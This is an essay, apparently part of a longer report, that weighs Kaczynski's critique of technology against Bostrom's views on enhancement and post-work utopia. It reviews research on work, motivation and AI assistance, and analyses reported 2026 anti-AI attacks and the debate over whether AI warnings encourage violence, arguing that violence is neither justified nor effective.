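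In a passage quoted in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski says that a primitive man threatened by hunger can travel in search of food, while modern people are helpless against many threats. But travel would not help a child who already had malaria. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) found that nearly half of children died before adulthood in the hunter-gatherer societies they reviewed.

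This is a strong argument against going back, but it doesn't establish how much further we should go. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom said that today's world would simply be better without childhood leukemia. But he thought that if people kept adding improvements, the result would eventually become unattractive, like a face after too much plastic surgery.

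### Bostrom on the dignity of enhanced people

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answered McKibben and other writers who oppose using technology to change human nature. He distinguished two senses of "dignity", a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect and a kind of excellence that some people have more of than others. He argued that people with greatly enhanced bodies and minds could have dignity in both senses, and that respecting them would not require anyone else to lose status. Western societies extended full moral status to women, people without property and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

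Leo XIV's own teaching partly supports this. He writes that every human being has dignity simply because God willed and loves them, and that no failure can reduce it (52–53). If so, a drug or an implant can't reduce it either, and his objection must rest on how people who want to perfect humanity come to treat those who remain imperfect.

The bioethicist Leon Kass warned that complete technical control of human nature would turn people into contented cows, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that most of Huxley's characters are less capable than we are because their rulers deliberately stunted their minds. To prevent such a world, he would let individuals decide which enhancements to use. Kaczynski would expect that freedom to disappear as enhancements became compulsory in practice. But the pressure he described came largely from employers, who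 would have much less influence if nobody needed a job.

Bostrom was less convincing about designing children. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that people who designed their descendants would hold them in bondage even after the designers had died. Bostrom answered that the descendants would have better technology and could reverse any change they disliked. This answer holds only if the change leaves them able to dislike it. The kind elite in Kaczynski's scenario removes people's wish to run their own lives, which would leave them with no reason to want that wish restored.

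Bostrom rejects the idea that nature knows best. He lists cancer, dementia and starvation among the natural things he thinks people are wise to refuse. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a later footnote in which he imagines an advanced civilization arriving on Earth and insisting on preserving its predators. These examples show that natural things can be terrible, but McKibben could agree and still value a life that nobody planned.

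It is harder to judge whether enhanced people would have more dignity in the sense of excellence. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Bostrom imagines a posthuman world without confronting the warnings against it by Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher who wrote about dignity.

### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" condition, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the easier problem. A culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could make up for it. But a superintelligence might also make self-improvement pointless, because tiny machines could exercise people's bodies while they slept and an AI could put new skills directly into their brains.

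Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility.

| Answer | Example | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Lasting joy without the harm that drugs do | A worthless life could feel just as good |
| Rich experience | An enhanced mind that enjoys beauty or understands physics deeply | The person only receives and never does anything |
| Activity for its own sake | A walk, or a game with friends | It makes no difference to the world |
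| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest on foot | The goal is arbitrary |
| Ties to other people and traditions | Making a gift by hand for someone you love | It works only if people still care who made the gift |

Artificial purpose depends on a rule against shortcuts. As Bostrom told Clearer Thinking, golfers don't carry the ball to each hole, because using a club is part of the goal. People in his utopia could likewise choose goals they had to reach without help from an AI.

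In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, arranges the answers by how strict a reader is about what counts as cheating. He describes an option for people who insist on making a difference to somebody: one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a reason to go. Alexander finds this gimmicky. He thinks religious ritual, which a robot can't perform on someone's behalf when it involves fasting, is the best the book can offer people who want a purpose that nobody invented for their benefit.

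Alexander isn't sure that even sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter could lift in two years, and competitions would lose most of their suspense. If everyone had an engineered body, unfair advantages would also be hard to define. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the machines don't help and a climber who falls can die.

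Chess is good evidence that people can enjoy a pursuit without being better at it than machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet the website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025. Players have far stronger chess programs on their phones, but they keep the contest human by treating secret help from a computer as cheating. But Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

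Chess players want to beat one another, and they can still do that when machines play better than any of them. A cancer researcher wants patients to live. If an AI finds the cure first, she gets her wish, but she can't continue her research as before. She might still enjoy the problem as a puzzle, knowing that no patient was waiting for her answer. Chess therefore shows that people can still enjoy difficult things once machines surpass them, but not that anyone will still be needed.

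Bostrom suggests that people may not have to be needed. According to Hammerton, Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value, and asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough. Leo XIV might like this idea, since Christians have long hoped to spend eternity contemplating God. But Hammerton notes that Bostrom neither defends his own theory of meaning systematically against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom leaves the main question unanswered.

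### Testing the power process

Kaczynski believed that industrial society already met people's physical needs with little effort on their part (61), so much of the harm he predicted should be visible now. Psychologists have studied several parts of his claim.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is the closest scientific counterpart to the power process. They argue that people everywhere need competence, autonomy and close ties to others. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and in all four countries those who felt these needs were met reported greater well-being. The survey can't show whether meeting the needs caused the well-being, since happy people may also feel more capable.

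Self-determination theory supports Kaczynski's view that people need to succeed at things. But Deci and Ryan define autonomy as acting willingly, for reasons a person accepts. A patient who gladly follows her doctor's advice is autonomous in this sense, though Kaczynski would call her dependent. Close relationships are also central to the theory, but not to Kaczynski's power process. In 2006, Ryan and two colleagues found that people enjoyed video games more when the games made them feel competent and autonomous. An invented goal can therefore meet both needs, at least for a short time.

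The classic study of unemployment supports Kaczynski more. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. About three-quarters of its families had nobody in regular work. People had far more time to read, and the village library had stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men drifted through the day and lost track of time. Women had also lost their jobs, but they still had homes to run and kept more of their routine.

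These families were also very poor, so we can't tell how much of their apathy came from idleness. Later research separates the causes better. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. But Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, though their days changed little otherwise. Part of their unhappiness had apparently come from the shame of not working when others expected them to, which should fade in a world where nobody has a job.

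To separate the effect of work from the effect of money, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others the same amount of cash without work. The work improved people's mental well-being much more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is good evidence that people need something to do. But the researchers had designed the job, so the workers benefited from the kind of assigned task that Kaczynski thought couldn't satisfy people. The refugees also had very few other ways to spend their time, unlike the people in Bostrom's utopia.

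Kaczynski thought that people in primitive societies suffered less stress and were more satisfied than modern people (45). Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 small-scale communities around the world, most of which had very little money. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about the same as in rich countries, and in four communities it was above 8. People don't need great wealth to be satisfied. But many of these communities farm, herd and trade, so they don't represent how people lived before agriculture. The large differences between them also suggest that small-scale life doesn't guarantee satisfaction.

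Kaczynski rejected the idea that primitive life was a paradise. In *The Truth About Primitive Life* (2008), he attacked anarcho-primitivists, who want to abandon civilization altogether, for claiming that hunter-gatherers worked only a few hours a day and treated men and women as equals. Expressive Egg's *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life* describes the essay as an awkward surprise for the anarchist John Zerzan and others who had admired the manifesto. But the essay made Kaczynski's position more consistent, because by his own theory an easy life in the forest would have been as unsatisfying as an easy life in a city.

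This research supports the part of Kaczynski's theory that says people suffer when they have nothing worthwhile to do and no say in their lives. It gives little support to his claims that people's goals must involve survival or that people must pursue them outside large organizations.

### How AI help affects motivation and skill

Experiments on AI assistance are a more direct test, though a very small one. In four online experiments published in *Scientific Reports*, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) had 3,562 people do short office tasks, such as writing a social media post or a performance review, with or without a chatbot, and then do a different task alone. The chatbot improved the work people did with it, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task. When people went from working with the AI to working alone, their interest in the work fell by about 11% on average and their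 boredom rose by about 20%, but they also felt more in control.

The participants regained some autonomy but enjoyed the work less, which only partly fits Kaczynski's view. Perhaps writing alone seemed tedious because an AI had just done the hard parts, in which case people who always had the AI might never notice the tedium. The tasks were also brief and set by strangers, and participants rated their own feelings within minutes.

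Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people in the Boston area to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt less strongly that the essay was theirs. Feeling less ownership of something a machine mostly wrote may be accurate judgement rather than psychological harm. The sample was also small, and the researchers released the results before peer review.

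Two studies measured how using AI affects learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research for Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

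The loss of skill in these studies is fairly large, but it depends on how people use the AI and how developers design it. The studies also lasted only hours or weeks, and a person who spends twenty minutes with a chatbot still has a job, a family and plans. They can't show how people would feel after thirty years in which no one needed their work.

### What evidence can't settle

Researchers could learn much more about whether people would feel purposeless by following communities with secure incomes and little paid work, to see whether people stayed interested in what they did once the novelty wore off. Kaczynski would be wrong about what human beings need if most of these people flourished for decades on gardening, games and friendship, and largely right if they became miserable unless somebody altered their brains.

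No such result could answer his further objection that people engineered by others to live without real goals might be happy but would not be free (174). Whether a contented person who directs nothing has a good life is a question about values. Someone who thinks only feelings matter will say yes, while someone who thinks a good life requires directing it oneself will say no, even if everyone living that way disagrees.

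The philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from 1974, illustrates the same disagreement. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and Nozick expected most of us to refuse it. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could return to an unknown real life. Roughly half chose to stay. People's reluctance to enter may therefore come partly from attachment to the life they know. But even if everyone had chosen to stay, Nozick could still think they were making a mistake, because their choice would only show what they preferred.

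People who disagree about this can share a world if each can choose how much help to accept from the machines and can later change their mind. Someone who lost the wish to direct their own life could not change their mind about losing it, so altering people in that way calls for the most caution, even if everyone altered would be happy.

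## Violence, and the charge that AI warnings lead to it

People who object to a technology can vote, protest or live without it, as the Amish do, but Kaczynski killed people. Since April 2026, when a man allegedly firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some people in the AI industry have argued that warnings about AI push others towards violence. Whether they are right depends partly on what Kaczynski had to believe, beyond his criticism of technology, to justify killing.

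### The premises Kaczynski needed

In the manifesto, Kaczynski left open whether the revolution he wanted would be violent (4). He justified his killings separately, as a way to make the public notice ideas it would otherwise have ignored (96). To get from his criticism of technology to violence, he needed at least three more premises: that reform is impossible, that an early collapse is better than a late one, and that killing people helps bring about the collapse.

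Kaczynski's principles of history are too loose to show that reform is impossible. Even if reform were very unlikely to succeed, violence could be even less likely to. If lawful campaigns had a 5% chance of protecting people's freedom and violence had a 1% chance, someone who cared only about freedom should still choose the campaigns. Kaczynski argued that revolutions inspire more commitment than reforms do (141), but he had no example of a movement that had ended an industrial economy and kept people from rebuilding it.

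Kaczynski wanted an early collapse because he thought a larger system would do more harm when it collapsed (3, 167). The United Nations expects the world's population to grow from about 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If a collapse killed the same share of people at either date, the later one would kill about a quarter more. Causing a collapse now would reduce the expected number of deaths only if the chance of a later one was above 80%. In the manifesto, however, he treated the system's survival as an open question.

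Kaczynski's later prediction that competition will destroy all complex life gives him a better argument. If an early collapse killed half of humanity and a later one killed everyone, the threshold would fall to about 40%. But he offered no way to estimate the chance of the later collapse, and an early collapse would prevent it only if people never rebuilt. The calculation also leaves out the decades people would live before the later collapse.

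Kaczynski's bombs got his manifesto printed and made him famous, but they did not stop industry from growing. His own theory predicts this. If nobody controls the technological system, nobody he attacked could have stopped it, and other people could take over their work.

Research on political violence also counts against Kaczynski. Max Abrahms (2006) found that 28 groups that the American government listed as terrorist organizations had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence between 1900 and 2006, and found that about 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. None of these campaigns tried to end industry, and some groups may turn to violence because their chances are already poor. But Kaczynski needed evidence that killing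 works, and he had little except the publicity his own attacks brought him.

### Why a grave risk doesn't justify an attack

Someone could reject everything Kaczynski wanted and still think violence is justified to prevent human extinction. Most people accept that it can be right to kill an attacker to save an innocent person, so they may wonder why the same reasoning doesn't apply when eight billion lives are at stake.

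Philosophers who defend killing in self-defence usually set several conditions: the threat is serious enough, no less harmful response is available, force has a reasonable chance of stopping the threat, and the target is responsible for it. A belief that AI could kill everyone meets only the first. If an executive were killed, the company would appoint another and its rivals would carry on. Lawful responses also remain available, and in 2026 they led to local restrictions on data centers and to bills in Congress.

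The number of lives at stake can't show whether an attack would help, because it makes a harmful mistake as important as a success. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, but raising it by the same amount would lose as many. A tiny chance of success is therefore not enough to justify an attack, even if the stakes make it seem so. An attack would probably do harm by discrediting lawful critics, giving companies an excuse for secrecy, and making it harder for worried employees to speak openly.

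Yudkowsky and Soares do want governments to destroy an illegal data center if diplomacy fails. This could start a war, which is a serious objection to their plan. But unlike a lone attacker, governments would have authority under a treaty with published terms and could use it to stop every developer at once.

### The attacks and the state of the cases

The Mexican group Individualists Tending Toward the Wild (ITS) began attacking nanotechnology researchers in 2011. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* describes how the group started with a view of technology close to Kaczynski's and later spread to Argentina and Chile. Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012. By 2016 its members admitted they had no hope of winning, and they treated all of civilized humanity as guilty.

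ITS therefore no longer believed that killing advances an aim. Evidence that violence fails won't persuade people who don't expect it to achieve anything. The group also falsely claimed responsibility for several murders in the United States, so researchers who relied on its statements would overestimate how many people it killed.

Three cases from April 2026 have dominated recent discussion. They differ in motive and in how much the authorities have established.

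| Case | Reported or alleged motive | Injuries | Legal status, as far as known in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman | Opposition to data centers, judging by a note | None | No suspect publicly identified in April, and no arrest known since |
| Firebombing of Altman's home | Fear that AI will cause human extinction | None | The accused has pleaded not guilty to state charges; no conviction known |
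| Arrest of a man in Rome | Wish to destroy technological society, with Kaczynski as a model | No attack | Charged with terrorist training and glorifying crime; no verdict known |

The Indianapolis councilman, Ron Gibson, had backed a data center in his district. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reports that police called the shooting targeted but gave no motive. IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* reports that the FBI joined the investigation. The note is strong evidence that the attacker was angry about data centers, but it doesn't show whether the attacker feared AI itself.

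Residents had protested peacefully against the project for months, mainly over pollution and other local effects. WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reports that Gibson told a council meeting people were free to disagree but not to threaten violence. In April, organizers from the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors to expect opposition at election time, and the dispute has since fuelled campaigns against sitting councillors, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

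The 20-year-old from Texas accused of attacking Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and had written about his fear of extinction. Federal prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Courthouse News, but the federal complaint (US Department of Justice, 2026) charges him only with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

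His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she also accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case to win a billionaire's support. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. If the defence is right about the psychosis, warnings about AI may have shaped his fears but not been enough to make him violent.

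Police accuse the man arrested in Rome of using Instagram to incite followers to sabotage and to publish instructions for making weapons, according to Il Post's *La polizia ha arrestato un estremista anarchico con l'accusa di aver istigato* (2026). These charges are narrower than newspaper descriptions of him as planning attacks, and nobody has accused him of carrying one out. RTL 102.5's *Arrestato a Teramo anarchico che ispirandosi a Unabomber dava isruzioni su instagram* (2026) reports that a judge kept him in custody because his posts had become steadily more dangerous. It is unclear how many people he might have influenced, because RTL 102.5 gives him just over 20,000 followers and Il Post gives him 200,000.

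Other incidents had several motives. In January, a German anarchist group called Vulkangruppe cut off electricity to more than 45,000 homes in Berlin, according to HSToday. In May, two self-described ecofascists carried out a deadly attack on a mosque in San Diego. elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* reports that they also complained about low-quality AI content, but they chose to attack Muslims. In June, the FBI said it had stopped a plot against a fight at the White House. Abrams (2026) writes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose many grievances included the water that data centers use.

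Of these cases, only the attack on Altman's home is clearly connected to fear of human extinction. There is therefore only one relevant case from 2026 for judging whether warnings about superintelligence cause violence, and no court has yet decided what happened.

### What researchers have found

Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* is the main book on anti-technology extremism, meaning support for violence against people or infrastructure because of the harm technology is believed to do. Lubrano finds it among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists such as ITS, and ecofascists. These groups want very different societies, but all see technology as a single system that supports everything they oppose.

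Anyone who opposes technology as a whole can regard almost any laboratory, power line or engineer as part of the enemy. Most people who warn about AI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, object to only one type of machine. Their objection doesn't rule out violence against AI companies, but it gives no reason to attack technology in general.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed an explanation centred on AI. As Abrams summarizes it, people's grievances come from changes in the economy, in the power of governments and institutions, and in their social and personal lives. These grievances become more dangerous because people can't find anyone to hold responsible for the harm and because AI changes faster than laws can respond.

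This explains why opponents of AI come from so many political groups. But hundreds of millions of people live with these changes, and almost none of them attack anyone. Researchers would need to identify how the few attackers differ from everyone else. The differences might include mental illness, isolation or contact with violent groups.

In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Abrams separates people whose main goal is to destroy technology, or one kind of it, from extremists who add complaints about technology to another cause. Under this distinction, the mosque attack doesn't count as a simple case of opposition to AI. She argues that social media may draw people into either kind of violence, although examples of violent posts can't show how many readers they persuade.

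GNET also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust every institution may be more likely to report both. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults, roughly 130 million people, said they were more concerned than excited about AI, so concern alone is almost no help in predicting who will become violent.

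Claims of a rise in anti-technology violence rest on few cases. In June, Abrams wrote that the trend was accelerating, relying mainly on three American cases: the Indianapolis shooting, the attack on Altman's home and the White House plot. elDiarioAR describes a wave of attacks but opens with only four cases, including the Rome arrest and the mosque attack. The National reports a sharp rise in plots against 5G towers and other infrastructure in the United States and Canada, but gives no figures.

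Earlier campaigns did far more damage. HSToday estimates that the radical groups Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front caused nearly $43 million of damage in the United States within six years. But those groups tried not to hurt people, while two of the April cases involved attacks on homes. This is a good reason to take the new cases seriously even if there are only a few. To establish that the number is rising, researchers would have to count such attacks by the same rules over several years and separate those mainly about AI from those that merely mention it.

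### Who is to blame

After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that some people online called the attacker a hero. Lehane's concern is reasonable, because someone who hears often enough that a few named people are about to kill everyone may conclude that he should stop them himself.

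Some technical staff disagreed publicly with Lehane. One of them, whom The News International identifies only as Wolfe, condemned the violence but said it was "bad for the public discourse to lump all AI critics together". Wolfe thought people in the industry should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, distanced itself from the attack. Its leader, Maxime Fournes, said the group offers people "a peaceful, democratic path to act on concerns about AI", according to The News International. PauseAI said the accused had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). None of the messages openly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as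 ambiguous. If he is guilty, the forum didn't prevent the attack. But nobody can count the people who might have turned to violence without a campaign to join, so this case can't show that peaceful channels make no difference.

Veilleux-Lepage puts much of the blame on executives. His talks to policymakers about anti-technology extremism include a slide of quotations from technology company leaders, according to elDiarioAR. At a panel covered by The National, he said that people may despair when business leaders describe enormous disruption as inevitable.

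The executives have issued warnings themselves. In May 2023, Altman signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If talking about extinction amounts to inciting violence, then he has incited it too. Under American law, speakers commit incitement only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to cause it, and a general warning about a future technology meets neither condition.

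Warnings might still contribute to violence without being incitement, just as accurate reports of a war or a company's crimes might. That possibility doesn't make a warning false, and people can't vote on a danger that nobody will describe to them. But the risk of violence gives speakers a reason to say how uncertain they are, avoid portraying individual researchers as murderers, and explain what lawful action could achieve.

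Kaczynski's argument relied on the premise that reform is impossible, so it is important to explain what lawful action can achieve. Campaigners who say politics can never stop AI give desperate people that premise, as do executives who say nothing can. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that voters and governments can prevent it. Veilleux-Lepage's account suggests that this hope makes violence less likely, but testing the idea would require interviews with people who considered violence and rejected it.

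### Was the Unabomber a "doomer"?

Kaczynski's prediction of extinction can't have motivated his killings, because he made it after he had committed them. Critics sometimes overlook this when they dismiss people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe as "doomers" like him. He began bombing in 1978 and argued mainly that technology was destroying freedom. He published his passage on AI in 1995, and he first argued that the technological system would destroy itself in 2011, when he had been in prison for 15 years.

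Even if the dates fitted, the comparison would make any belief Kaczynski held suspect, including some that optimists share. Kaczynski thought machines might one day do everything better than people can, and Kurzweil, who welcomes the prospect, thinks so too.

The far right's use of Kaczynski shows that such connections establish little, because a writer can't stop people from borrowing part of his argument for a purpose he despises. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto but replaced its attacks on leftism with attacks on multiculturalism, according to *Why Right-Wing Extremists Love the Unabomber* (Christ, 2021). White supremacists admire Kaczynski even though he rejected fascism and dismissed Nazism with contempt.

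An association can be useful evidence about a person if it involves more than a shared belief. Someone who praises Kaczynski's bombings or asks for the home addresses of AI researchers gives others reason to worry, but someone who merely agrees with him that people could come to depend on machines does not.

### Monitoring lawful critics

Abrams points to reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centers as a possible national security threat. She thinks investigators should instead look only for signs of violent intent, and politicians should answer the public's complaints. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage also warn against treating organized opposition to data centers, or calls for regulation, as extremism.

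Attacks are so rare that broad monitoring would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose ten of a million campaigners were planning violence, and an unusually good screening method identified all ten while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Investigators would have about 10,000 names, of which about one in a thousand would belong to a dangerous person. A direct threat or an attempt to obtain a weapon for an attack would narrow the list far more than a person's opinion of AI.

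American investigators have made this mistake before. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and the animal-rights group PETA. The inspector general found that some of the investigations had a weak factual basis, and that the FBI had classified cases about trespassing or vandalism as terrorism, which put some activists on a watch list.

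Monitoring could also increase the danger if it scared people away from public meetings and open forums, where others might notice that someone was becoming violent and try to dissuade him. Governments can respond to lawful opponents without rewarding attackers. New York has temporarily halted new data centers, which gives the state time to study their effects on water and the environment. Veilleux-Lepage said the halt helps make someone answerable for the harm.
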